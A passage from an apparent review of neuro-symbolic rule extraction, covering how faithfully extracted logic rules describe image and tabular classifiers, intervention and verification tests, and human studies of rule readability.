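Reporting agreement on the network's errors separately also helps. Suppose the network misclassifies 30 of 1,000 test pictures. Rules that always gave the true class would agree with it on none of the 30, while a perfect copy of the network would agree on all of them. Overall fidelity would be 97% for the rules and 100% for the copy, so they would look nearly the same. The drawback is the small sample. If rules repeat 20 of 30 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 83%, and a more accurate network would make even fewer errors to count.

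### Agreement on unfamiliar data

Two models can also agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) shows how far they can diverge. Its program starts with a population of 100 rule sets, then combines and alters them over 200 generations, favouring those that best reproduce a network's answers. The data are tables of medical measurements, and one table is derived from digitised images of breast tissue. The researchers trained the network only on cases whose measurements all lay in the middle of the range, and kept the cases with extreme values for testing.

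The table shows their results for breast cancer when the middle range held 80% of the data. The last column can be calculated from the accuracies. All figures are percentages.

| Test cases | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the range | 100 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Extreme values | 75.9 | 90.9 | 66.8 to 85.0 |

Kodavanti and colleagues regard the rules' 15-point lead over the network on extreme cases as a success. It is one if the rules are used as a classifier, but it also means they fail as a description of the network. Someone who relied on them would expect the network to be right on about 91% of extreme cases, when it is right on 76%.

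In another experiment, the researchers fitted rules to the network's answers on randomly generated inputs, as one would have to do without access to the original data. These rules were only 86.7% accurate on the extreme cases. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network is unreliable where it had little training data, and that the rules reproduced its mistakes there. They treat this as a drawback, but it may make the rules a better description of the network. These less accurate rules could agree with the network on up to 89% of the extreme cases, compared with at most 85% for the other rules.

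### The printed clause and the program that runs

Rules built into a model don't need to be tested against it if the reader sees the whole program with all its weights, but readers of αILP's results see only the clause with the largest share of the weight.

Suppose the red-triangle clause has a share of 0.9 and a blue-circle clause has the remaining 0.1. If their scores on a picture are r and b, the output is 0.9r + 0.1b, and the program classifies the picture as positive when this exceeds 0.5.

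| r (red triangle) | b (blue circle) | Output | Program | Printed clause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | positive | positive |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | negative | negative |
| 0.48 | 1 | 0.53 | positive | negative |
| 0.52 | 0 | 0.47 | negative | positive |

The blue circle can change the answer only if r is between about 0.44 and 0.56. A detector whose scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1 will rarely produce such a value, so the printed clause is a good summary in this case. The αILP tutorial, by contrast, ended with a top share of only 0.34, so if the printed clause failed and all the others held, the output would be 0.66 and the answer would be "positive". With clear-cut facts, the printed clause is guaranteed to determine the answer by itself only if its share is above 0.5.

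Other systems lose accuracy when they turn a trained network into a readable formula, as pix2rule does when it rounds its weights. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) shows how this happens. Many rule-learning networks attach a gate to each condition, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the condition counts. Suppose a gate is 0.6 and its condition has the value 0.7. A network that multiplies them gets 0.42, which is below 0.5, so it outputs "no". The printed formula rounds both numbers up to 1, which gives "yes".

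They measured the effect on 12 tabular datasets with MLLP, an existing system that multiplies in this way. Its average F1 score was 0.87 as a network and 0.84 as printed rules. On a chess dataset, the score dropped from 0.83 to 0.74. On a bank marketing dataset, the printed rules scored higher than the network (0.75 against 0.69), which is also a mismatch, since rules that beat the network can't be giving the same answers.

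The gap was much larger in a task with images. Each picture showed a finished game of noughts and crosses, with handwritten digits as the marks (0 for X, 1 for O and 2 for an empty square). The systems learned only from whether X had won. One system was a Differentiable Logic Network, which builds deep nests of simple logical operations. Its F1 score was 0.96 as a trained network but 0.37 as a formula, below the 0.39 from always giving the more common answer. To evaluate the formulas, the researchers first named the perception network's outputs by their average response to each digit, so poor naming may account for part of the drop.

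Bizzaro and Daniele avoid the rounding problem by using Gödel logic, in which "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" changes x to 1 − x. In the example above, the smaller of 0.6 and 0.7 is 0.6, so the network outputs "yes", matching the formula. This works in general because the smaller or larger of two numbers is always one of the two, so whether the result exceeds 0.5 depends only on which inputs do. Rounding at the start therefore gives the same answer as rounding at the end.

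The system's accuracy on the tabular data averaged 0.85 both before and after rounding, slightly below the 0.89 of an ordinary neural network. In the game, one version found the exactly correct formula, with all eight winning lines, in 4 of 30 runs.

This guarantee covers only the step from the perception network's outputs to the answer.

### Editing the picture

A test set may not contain any picture on which a rule and the alternative rules make different predictions. An *intervention* creates one. Someone changes one thing in a scene, works out what the rule predicts for the new version, and runs the model on it.

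The natural first test is to change a picture so that one of the rule's conditions fails, but this may not be enough. Suppose a network classifies a picture of a red triangle and a blue circle as positive. The proposed rule is that the picture must contain a red triangle, but a rival rule is that it must contain a triangle and something red, which could be different objects.

| Edit | Red triangle | Triangle and something red |
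|---|---|---|
| Paint the triangle blue | negative | negative |
| Paint the circle yellow | positive | positive |
| Swap the two colours | negative | positive |

Under both rules, the first edit flips the answer, so a flip would not favor either one. Only the swap distinguishes between them. A good edit therefore violates the proposed rule but still satisfies a plausible rival, which means someone has to think of the rival before designing the edit.

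The second edit is a control that changes about as much of the picture as the first but nothing that either rule mentions. If the answer flipped here too, the network might just be sensitive to any editing. Recording the score as well as the answer also helps, because an edit that lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.55 clearly matters even though the answer stays the same.

For a program with several clauses, the prediction has to come from the whole program. If one clause requires a red triangle and another accepts pictures with a blue circle, removing the triangle from a picture that contains both should not change the answer. The edits also have to be new, because LIME-Aleph learned its rule from the network's answers to pictures it had altered, so those results can't test the rule.

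Extracted rules allow a more detailed check because we can observe the predicate as well as the answer. For example, suppose a rule classifies a room as a bedroom if the filter named `bed1` is on, and someone paints the bed out of a photograph.

| Filter `bed1` | Network's answer | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| turns off | changes | the result fits the rule |
| turns off | stays "bedroom" | the network doesn't need this filter here |
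| stays on | changes | the network responds to the bed by another route |
| stays on | stays "bedroom" | the filter probably responds to something else |

The first row still doesn't prove that the filter caused the change, since removing the bed will have affected many filters. Activation patching can test this by keeping the edited photograph but restoring the old value of `bed1` inside the network. If the answer returns to "bedroom", that filter was carrying the information.

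### Switching off units

Researchers can also test a rule by switching off the unit behind a predicate while leaving the image unchanged. For a rule extracted by a system like NeSyFOLD, they would have to do this in the original network, with its final layers in place. In the hybrid of filters and rules, changing a filter used in a rule can change the answer by design, so the result would not show whether the original network relies on that filter. A rule with high fidelity can still fail this test, as happened with the teapot network in the CoReX experiments.

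This test isn't conclusive either way, however. The answer may stay the same because another filter carries the same information and compensates, or it may change only because the network behaves oddly when a unit that normally never reaches zero is set to zero.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, start from the units that feed a classifier's last layer. In the networks they study, this layer computes a score for each class k by adding up contributions:

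score of k = bₖ + Σ Wₖⱼ zⱼ,

where zⱼ is the value of unit j, Wₖⱼ is its weight for class k, and bₖ is a constant. For a given image, the program sorts the units by how much they contribute to the winning class. It adds them one at a time, together with their contributions to every other class, and stops as soon as the original class has the highest score. These selected units are then enough to reproduce the answer with all the others set to zero.

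A unit can be enough to produce an answer without being needed for it. Suppose three units contribute 4, 3 and 3 to "squirrel" and 1 each to "fox", and the constants are zero. The first unit alone gives squirrel 4 and fox 1, so the program selects only that unit. Without that unit, squirrel still wins by 6 to 2.

The researchers applied this to four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They turned each selected unit into a predicate by setting a threshold for each class. The threshold was the unit's weakest response among the training images for which the program had selected that unit. The table shows how many predicates were on in a typical image and how many units the program selected.

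| Network | Predicates on (median) | Units selected (median) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 7 | 3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 9 | 4 |
| Swin-T | 15 | 7 |

For one class, a ConvNeXt predicate was on in 93.0% of the images, but the program selected its unit in only 9.3%. Methods such as NeSyFOLD learn rules from a table of which filters are on, so a filter that is on for nearly every image of a class looks like an excellent condition for a rule, even if it contributes little to the network's score.

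The thresholds worked well on new images. Between 98.6% and 99.5% of the units selected for those images already had a predicate for that class, and between 97.4% and 98.9% of the units with a predicate passed the threshold.

Geng and colleagues intervene on the image to find out what a predicate responds to. The program uses a heat map for the unit to pick a region of the image, blurs that region, and checks whether the predicate turns off. If the predicate stays on, the program adds areas where the heat map is weaker and tries again. It accepts the first region whose blurring turns the predicate off. If no region does, the predicate has no location in that image.

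This is better evidence than a heat map alone, because it shows that changing the region changes the unit's response. But the test only checks whether the predicate changes, not whether the network's answer does. The result also depends on how far the unit's response is above the threshold. If the threshold is 2.0 and the response is 2.1, a blur that weakens the response by 5% turns the predicate off. If the response is 8, the blur has to remove three-quarters of it. Geng and colleagues also warn that a blurred patch is unusual, so a unit may react to the blur as well as to the missing content.

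Knowing which image region a predicate responds to does not determine what to call it. One ResNet predicate responded to fox ears in some classes and church tops in others, perhaps because both are triangular, and people still had to look at the examples and choose a name.

Chuqin Geng also led the work on a related system for tables and text, which Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, describe. It looks for units that separate one class from the rest. For a threshold t, it scores a unit by

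purity = (share of the class with a response of at least t) + (share of the other classes with a response below t).

A unit that separates the class perfectly scores the maximum of 2. The best units for each class become predicates, and a decision-tree program combines them into short rules. On four small tabular datasets, the rules agreed with the networks on 90.3% to 92.7% of cases.

The researchers then tried a language model that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules from its last layer were 80.58% accurate, and the model itself was 80.59% accurate. Although nearly equal, these figures guarantee agreement on only about 61% of the tweets, because the rules and the model could be wrong about entirely different ones.

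Here the researchers masked a word and checked whether a clause that had been true became false. In the last layer, the words that made the main clause for sadness false when masked included "sad", "lost" and "depression". In the first layer, they were mostly words like "the", "of" and "when", and the rules were only 39% accurate. Like the test with blurred regions, this one shows whether the input affects the clause, but not whether the model's answer would change. The words also don't fully account for what the rules do. When the researchers used them to identify sad tweets, the F1 score was 0.499, which is low, though higher than the 0.297 from a standard emotion dictionary.

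### Proving a rule for every input

All these tests use a limited number of examples, whereas a formal proof covers every input. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines a rule as a statement φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input x and ψ is a condition on the network's output N(x). The network obeys the rule if the statement holds for every x.

Such a proof can be short. Take pictures with only two pixels, whose brightnesses x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and a network that computes

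N(x) = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

and answers "positive" if the result exceeds 1. The proposed rule is that a picture is positive if x₁ is at least 0.8 and x₂ is at most 0.2. Within those limits, the smallest possible output is 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. The rule therefore holds for infinitely many pictures, and one calculation proves it.

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, z). Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, where it passes its input through unchanged. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the network is simple arithmetic that a computer can check quickly. But 50 units can have up to 2⁵⁰ on/off combinations, about a million billion, and image classifiers have far more than 50 units.

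Wurm proves that checking a rule for a ReLU network is coNP-complete, as is checking a rule set for reasoning shortcuts. The proof turns any logic puzzle of a certain type into a network whose output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when there is no solution, so a fast method for checking rules would also solve these puzzles quickly, which no known method does. Refuting a rule can be much easier, because one counterexample is enough. The result concerns the hardest cases, and a particular small network may be easy to check.

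Wurm also calls a set of rules *consistent* if some network could satisfy all of them, and *exhaustive* if they leave at most one possible output for every input. Suppose one rule classifies every picture with a red triangle as positive, and another classifies every picture with a blue circle as negative. These rules are not consistent, because they contradict each other on a picture with both shapes, and not exhaustive, because they leave a picture with neither undecided. NeSyFOLD avoids contradictions by stopping at the first rule that holds, but a program of this kind can still leave some inputs undecided. In NeSyViT's first program for three kinds of room, one combination of units satisfied no rule.

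A further theorem shows that if a finite set of rules of this kind is both consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network, the network must give the same output for every input. Suppose the output varies. Then it varies within some small region where each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. We can build a second network that rearranges the outputs slightly within that region. It produces only values that the first network also produces there, so it satisfies every rule. Two different networks then satisfy the same rules, so the rules are not exhaustive.

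The theorem is about exact numerical outputs, and it's less discouraging for class labels. If the input is a single number x, the two rules "positive if x is at least 0" and "otherwise negative" determine the label for every input, but not the score behind it.

### Networks that can be read as formulas

It would be simpler if the network were a formula to begin with. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, works with networks for which this can be exactly true. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. With two inputs x and y, both with weight 1, the constant determines what the neuron computes:

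- With the constant −1, the output is max(0, x + y − 1). This is "and" in Łukasiewicz logic, a logic with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.
- With the constant 0, the output is min(1, x + y), which is "or".

A neuron with a weight of −1 and a suitable constant computes "not". If every neuron in a trained network has one of these forms, we can write down the formula exactly, one neuron at a time.

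The difficulty is getting training to end with whole-number weights in the right combinations. Leandro tried three training methods on six sets of tabular data, with ten runs each. Two of the methods always produced whole numbers, but many of the neurons still didn't match a logical operation, and the extraction program had to substitute the closest formula it could find. Only one formula was an exact reading of its network. It came from MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying robots, and was 97.2% accurate:

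F = ¬(body_shape ⊕ jacket_colour),

where ¬ means "not" and ⊕ means "or". Each name stands for one particular value of the feature, which the formula doesn't show.

Leandro attributes the other 2.8% to wrong labels in the data, but the definition of MONK-3 suggests a different explanation. A robot belongs to the class if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal, or if it has a green jacket and holds a sword. The formula seems to include only the first alternative. It would therefore miss robots with a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body, which make up 12 of the 432 test cases, or 2.8%. If so, the formula still describes the network perfectly, because the network never learned the second alternative either.

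Even an exact formula can mislead a reader who takes "and" in its everyday sense. Suppose a detector gives an object 0.7 for "red" and 0.7 for "triangle", and the cut-off for counting as true is 0.5. The conjunction is 0.7 in Gödel logic, 0.49 with multiplication, and 0.4 in Łukasiewicz logic. In the last two cases, the object counts as red and as a triangle but not as a red triangle. This problem doesn't arise when every input is exactly 0 or 1, as most of the inputs in these tables were, but image detectors rarely give such values.

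### Why a proof about pixels doesn't settle "red" or "cube"

Proving that a network answers "positive" whenever a picture contains a red cube requires writing "contains a red cube" as a condition on the pixels. The rules in Wurm's theorems use conditions such as "this input lies between 0.6 and 0.8", or inequalities that combine several inputs. Nobody has a formula like this that fits all pictures of cubes and no others. A small cube in one corner and a large one in the middle may share few pixel values. Even "red" is difficult to define, because a red cube in shadow can have the same pixel values as a brown cube in bright light.

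A proof that a network obeys a rule on every input must cover a vast number of inputs that aren't pictures of anything. A network might obey the rule on every photograph ever taken but break it on a grid of random dots. The proof would then fail for a reason irrelevant to how people use the network.

The perception module can supply the missing definition, so that an image "contains a red cube" if the module's outputs for "red" and "cube" are both high for the same object. The statement is then precise enough to prove, but the proof covers only the module's outputs and doesn't establish whether the "cube" detector responds only to cubes.

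Computer-generated scenes offer a better option, at least in principle. The program that draws them specifies where each cube goes, so a proof could cover every scene it can draw, for all positions, sizes and colours. "Cube" would then have a definition that doesn't depend on the network. But the proof would have to include the drawing program as well as the classifier, which would make the calculation, which is already hard, more difficult, and it would apply only to cubes drawn by that program.

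## Do such rules help people understand and correct a model?

A rule can pass every test described so far and still be useless to the person who reads it. Claims that learned rules are readable often rest on their form alone. For example, Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020) write in *Turning 30* that people can read ILP's output because it consists of logic programs. Only experiments with people can show whether they read it correctly.

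Such an experiment can measure whether people *understand the rule*, meaning they can work out what follows from it when given the facts. It can also measure whether they can *predict the model*, meaning they can say how it will classify a new picture. People who understand the rule may still be unable to predict the model. Someone who applied NeSyFOLD's rules for ten kinds of room without a mistake would predict the original network's answer less than half the time.

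### Are shorter rules easier to use?

Researchers often measure readability by rule-set size, the total number of conditions in all the rules. Kodavanti and colleagues, for instance, call this count a "proxy for explainability" and have their program minimise it.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested how the size and form of rules affect the people who use them. They wrote rules by hand about which foods or medicines suit aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants chose a recommendation that fitted the rules (simulation), checked a given recommendation (verification), or said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was correct (counterfactual). The rules were supposedly the whole system, so understanding them was the same as predicting the system.

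The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed data from 367. They excluded nearly all the others for failing the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already follow such rules. The table shows how each change affected the time, in seconds, that people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Foods | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
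| One more term in each line's output | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more newly defined concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Definitions written into the lines instead of named separately | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +0.9 | +1.9 |

The two effects involving new concepts were significant in both settings, and the effect of repetition in neither. By the published p-values, the effects of lines and output terms were significant only for medicines. (The paper's text says foods, which is presumably a slip.)

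None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and think the participants coped with harder rules by taking longer. In an earlier version with 600 recruits, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), accuracy did fall slightly as the rules got longer.

The type of question mattered more. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high for counterfactual questions as for simulation questions. This is a concern for testing a rule by editing pictures, because whoever designs an edit has to work out how the rule's answer would change.

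Other studies of rule length have mixed results. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes a survey sent to 70 undergraduates, who used several kinds of rule model to make predictions. They took less than half as long with the most concise kind as with two older ones. But in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), people judged which rule was more plausible in each of 158 pairs. They tended to prefer the longer rule on two of the four datasets and didn't clearly prefer the shorter one on any. This suggests that people don't automatically find a shorter rule more convincing, though the experiment didn't measure understanding or prediction.

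Rule-set size is therefore a reasonable, rough guide to reading time, but a poor guide to whether people will get the answer right. It also underweights some conditions. In NeSyFOLD's kitchen rule, `not ab1(X)` counts as one condition, as `cabinet1(X)` does, although the reader has to look up what `ab1` means. The rule and its three exceptions together have 11 conditions. Written without the named exceptions, they become a single statement with eight: `cabinet1` is on, `cabinet4` or `cabinet8` is on, `bed1` is off or `cabinet2` is on, and `toilet1` is off or `cabinet5` or `cabinet6` is on. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that people might read this version faster, though nobody seems to have tested this with rules like these.

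### Can people learn from a machine-learned program?

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard he called ultra-strong machine learning. A program meets it if people who study what the program has learned do better at the task than people who study only the data. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, tested an ILP system called Metagol against this standard.

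The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew logic and the programming language Prolog. Their task was to judge which pairs of substances react in an invented chemistry. Unknown to the students, the rule had the same structure as "X is a grandparent of Y". One group of 22 first tried to find the rule from examples. Only one student succeeded, and the researchers left that student out of the score analysis. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs. After seeing the four clauses that Metagol had learned, they averaged 5.24. A second group, which saw the clauses without first trying to find the rule, averaged 4.33.

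These effects are large. The first group's average rose by about 1.7 standard deviations, and the second group scored about 1.1 standard deviations above the first group's initial average. But the initial score may understate what the students had learned from the examples, because many probably left questions unanswered instead of guessing. Five of the seven questions asked only whether a relation held, so random guessing would have given an average of 2.5 correct answers on those five.

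In another experiment, 78 students read short programs about family relations. They found the programs easier when the predicates had familiar names such as `father`. They did worst on the program for "ancestor", which refers to itself, even though it was among the shortest. Only 32 students could say what it defined. They averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for students who named it wrongly.

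In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues found that learned rules can also do harm. They used a game with the same structure as noughts and crosses, disguised as a contest for islands and resources. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine others, and then chose moves in 15 more. During training, half also saw explanations in words and pictures that the researchers had adapted from a learned logic program.

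The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 with middling initial scores, 29 in each group. The effect of the explanations depended on how far away the win was:

- *One move*: the explanations made no clear difference.
- *Two moves*: people who saw the explanations did better than those who didn't (p = 0.028). The rule is short. It says to make a move that leaves you with two pairs, each one step from winning, and your opponent with none.
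- *Three moves*: scores fell after people saw the explanations (p = 0.005). This rule takes seven clauses when written out in full.

Earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played well. A trial of the new game with students was inconclusive because the analysis included only nine people.

Ai and colleagues suggest that a program harms people when it is too large for them to take in, and helps only if it saves them mental effort. They put the size limit at two clauses for the online participants and four for the students. However, they estimated these limits from what participants in the same experiments wrote about their moves, so testing the limits would require a new experiment. Ai, Langer and colleagues later found in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) that people understood some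 tasks better when they learned simpler concepts first. A long rule might therefore do less harm if people learned it in parts.

The 2018 experiments by Muggleton and colleagues measured whether people could understand and apply a rule, and the game experiments by Ai and colleagues measured how well people played. Neither set of experiments studied image classifiers. Participants received the relevant facts directly, so there was no perception module to make mistakes and no network whose answers they had to predict.

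### Can people predict an image classifier?

Stan and colleagues found few studies with human participants among the 273 they reviewed. Two recent ones involve image models, but neither tests whether people can use a learned logic program to predict a classifier's behavior.

Geng and colleagues tested VisionLogic with 465 people. Participants saw images with the model's answers and an explanation, tried to infer how the model decided, and then predicted its answers on new images. VisionLogic helped people significantly more than two established methods, ACE and CRAFT, when the classes were huskies and wolves, or otters and beavers. With kit foxes and red foxes, its lead over them was not significant, and no method did better than the baseline. The explanations were highlighted parts of images, so the study doesn't show whether a clause would have helped.

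*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses logical formulas to describe what individual units in a network respond to. The researchers recruited 100 people with proven skill at evaluating AI output and asked them to assess explanations of 60 units against the visible regions of images. Their assessments mainly test whether the words fit the images. The researchers also acknowledge that the complexity of the formulas limits who can take part in such a study.

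### A medical professional edits the rules

In *From explanation to intervention*, Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) let an expert change rules extracted from a CNN. They trained the CNN to tell healthy chest X-rays from those with pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. ERIC extracted the rules, and a separate program matched the CNN's filters to parts of the body.

The first rules used five filters. One responded to the upper mediastinum (the upper part of the space between the lungs), one to the outline of the heart, and two to the right collarbone. The fifth had no clear meaning. An experienced medical professional saw no meaningful connection between the last three and the disease. The researchers removed these three and added two filters for the areas where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs. The table shows the results in per cent. Sensitivity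 is the share of effusions recognised, and specificity the share of healthy X-rays recognised as healthy.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fidelity to the CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 95.0 | 97.5 | |
| Original rules | 93.0 | 96.0 | 98.2 |
| Edited rules | 93.0 | 96.5 | 97.0 |

The edit barely lowered accuracy. But these percentages fit the 400 training images (200 of each class) and not the 80 validation images, since 93% of 40 is not a whole number. If they were measured on the training images, the gain in specificity is a single X-ray, and the table doesn't show how the edited rules would do on new patients.

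The edit also did not change the CNN, and the edited rules agreed with it slightly less often. If the CNN relies on the collarbone, it still does, but the rules no longer show it. Ngan and colleagues note that the collarbone may reveal how the patient was positioned. Position could be a confounder if, for example, sicker patients are more often X-rayed in bed. In that case, the mention of the collarbone was a useful warning, and removing it made the rules more plausible but less faithful to the CNN.

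The CNN doesn't depend only on filters with a clear anatomical meaning. In the researchers' tests, it was 96.2% accurate with all its filters on, 94.3% with only the anatomically meaningful ones on, and 93.0% with only the others on. Either group was nearly enough by itself, so an expert could remove every suspicious filter from the rules while the CNN continued to use the information those filters carry.

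The edited rules could replace the CNN's final layers, and the expert's changes would then affect real decisions. Otherwise, someone would have to retrain the CNN, as NeSyBiCor does. The study didn't measure whether the expert understood the rules correctly or could predict the CNN's answers.

### Two ways to misread a logic program

Someone who knows what every predicate means can still misread a program by ignoring the order of its rules. Programs from NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT stop at the first rule that holds, so a photograph of a studio flat with a bed and a refrigerator may be classified as a bedroom or a kitchen, depending on which rule comes first. Rule order matters only in some logic programs, so readers also need to know how a program runs. Cropper and colleagues point out that reordering clauses can change how a Prolog program behaves, but not one in Datalog, a more restricted language.

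Rule-set size doesn't count the unwritten condition in each rule that all earlier rules have failed. In a program of 43 rules with one condition each, the last rule applies only when the previous 42 have failed. Writing out those failures for every rule would increase the total from 43 conditions to 1 + 2 + … + 43 = 946. The omission matters little if only one condition is ever true at a time, but a reader can't tell that from the rules.

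Some evidence suggests that people find ordered rules harder to understand. Muggleton and colleagues summarise a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, in which people answered questions about unordered rules faster and more accurately than questions about ordered ones. With unordered rules, they were also three times as accurate when describing a class in their own words.

The second mistake is to read "not" as evidence that something is absent. One of the original X-ray rules was

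¬ET ∧ ¬PA → effusion,

where ET is the filter for the upper mediastinum and PA is the one without a clear meaning. Read literally, the rule seems to apply to patients who have no upper mediastinum. But as with NeSyFOLD's `not bed1(X)`, ¬ET means only that the filter's response did not exceed its threshold. Ngan and colleagues associate this with a hazy area where the airways are hard to see.

The signs are reversed for QN, the filter for the outline of the heart. A strong response tends to go with fluid, and ¬QN with a clear, healthy outline. A doctor who read "not" the same way for both filters would misunderstand one of them, even though each label names the correct part of the body.

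## Does the method work beyond scenes of simple shapes?

αILP's best results come from computer-drawn shapes on a plain background. Detectors rarely make mistakes on such pictures, because the objects have clear outlines and clean colours. The designers also know every shape and colour that can occur. They can be sure that a short rule fits all the labels, because they used that rule to assign them.

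In photographs, objects overlap, and it isn't obvious which of them to describe. Helff, Stammer and colleagues point out in *V-LoL* (2023) that even a description of a toy train could list just the wagons and their loads or include the screws and reflections. The labels may not follow a rule either. In a published collection of photographic puzzles, Wust and colleagues found one about gift boxes with pink ribbons in which both test photographs, one positive and one negative, show white ribbons.

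### Toy trains with harder rules

V-LoL keeps the computer-drawn pictures but makes the rules harder. It is a three-dimensional version of a puzzle that Ryszard Michalski published in 1980, in which the solver has to work out why some trains are eastbound and others westbound. The cars differ in colour, length, walls, roof, number of axles and load, so a single car can take about 22,000 forms. Helff and colleagues used three rules for "eastbound":

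- *Theory X*: the train has a short, closed car, or it has a barrel somewhere behind a golden vase.
- *Numerical*: the position of some car equals both its number of loads and its number of axles.
- *Complex*: the train meets one of three conditions. The simplest is that it has three cars of different colours, and the other two compare car positions with numbers of axles or loads.

The experiment compared ordinary neural networks, two ILP programs given the true facts about each train, and systems that combine a network with rule learning. The ILP programs were Aleph and the newer Popper. The combined systems were αILP and versions of Aleph and Popper that got their facts from an object detector. Each method learned from 1,000 pictures.

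The neural networks did reasonably well on Theory X but much worse on the other two rules. αILP did best on Theory X, which is encouraging because that rule contains an "or" that αILP's search for candidates could easily have handled badly. But its accuracy fell sharply on the other two rules, and Helff and colleagues suspect that its mode declarations and settings partly caused this. Aleph with a detector was the most reliable across all three rules, although its running time and memory use grew exponentially with the number of pictures. Popper with a detector failed to learn the complex rule because it got stuck in endless loops.

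Helff and colleagues also edited test pictures for Theory X. In the first test, they took westbound trains with a barrel in front of a vase and swapped the two loads. Westbound trains have no short, closed car, so only the new order makes them eastbound. In the second, they took eastbound trains with a vase in front of a barrel and removed all the roofs, which shouldn't change the answer. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after each edit.

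| Method | Loads swapped | Roofs removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 85.4 → 30.0 | 99.4 → 29.4 |
| Vision transformer | 79.4 → 49.5 | 98.9 → 51.1 |
| αILP | 100 → 100 | 99.8 → 100 |
| Aleph with a detector | 99.8 → 98.0 | 99.8 → 100 |
| Popper with the true facts | 95.7 → 3.6 | 100 → 36.1 |

Popper's result is the most surprising because Popper was given the true facts, so errors in perception can't explain it. After the swap, it still classified 96% of the trains as westbound, so its programs must have almost entirely missed the part about the vase and the barrel. Such a program can still do well on ordinary test pictures if few trains are eastbound for that reason alone. A reader would see a clear rule about real properties of the trains, with no sign that half of the definition was missing.

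When the test trains had seven cars instead of at most four, nearly every method lost accuracy. A correct rule about "some car" holds for a train of any length, so unless the detector caused the drop, many of the learned rules were probably wrong in ways that the shorter trains didn't expose.

### Inventing a predicate

αILP can only use the vocabulary that people give it. Sha, Shindo and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, present NeSy-π, which builds new predicates out of simpler ones and passes them to αILP.

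One of their patterns is that two objects are close together. For its own version of this pattern, αILP had a ready-trained `closeby` predicate. NeSy-π starts with only a measurement of distance, divided into 20 equal ranges from `rho0` to `rho19`. It first generates clauses that each use one range, such as "the distance is in `rho5`", and scores each clause C by

score(C) = (average value of C on positives) × (1 − average value of C on negatives).

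The distances in the positive scenes spread over several ranges, so no single-range clause covers them all. Without invented predicates, αILP's best clause scored 0.43. NeSy-π then joins sets of clauses with "or", gives each set a new name, and scores it in the same way. With n clauses there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 sets of two or more, which is over a million for n = 20, so the program limits the size of the sets and keeps only the best. This is what it found, with the definition of the new predicate first and its `in` conditions left out:

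```
inv_pred253(O1,O2) :- rho(O1,O2,rho4).
inv_pred253(O1,O2) :- rho(O1,O2,rho5).
inv_pred253(O1,O2) :- rho(O1,O2,rho6).
inv_pred253(O1,O2) :- rho(O1,O2,rho7).
inv_pred253(O1,O2) :- rho(O1,O2,rho8).

pos(X) :- in(O1,X), in(O2,X), inv_pred253(O1,O2).
```

This scored 0.91. "At a moderate distance" would be a more accurate name for `inv_pred253` than "close", the name that someone who knows the pattern will want to use. The predicate leaves out the four shortest ranges, so two objects that close together would fail the test. Presumably no training scene had such a pair, in which case adding those ranges could not have raised the score.

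Invented predicates of this kind list cases. In another of Sha and colleagues' examples, NeSy-π expresses "same colour" as "both blue or both red". This predicate would fail on a green pair, whereas a handwritten clause with a variable for the colour would still work. Invented predicates can also miss small differences. When the objects in a scene spelled out a letter, the rules rejected other letters with an average score of 0.98. The score fell to 0.77 for the right letter with one object missing, though Sha and colleagues got only 0.70 without invented predicates.

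### Learning from detections that may be wrong

NeSy-π still relies on a detector trained for its scenes, and a detector makes more mistakes on unfamiliar pictures. Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021), in *FFNSL*, describe a way to learn rules despite these mistakes. A pre-trained network turns each picture into facts, and its confidence sets a penalty for each example. The rule learner then looks for the program with the lowest cost:

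cost = length of the program + penalties of the examples it gets wrong.

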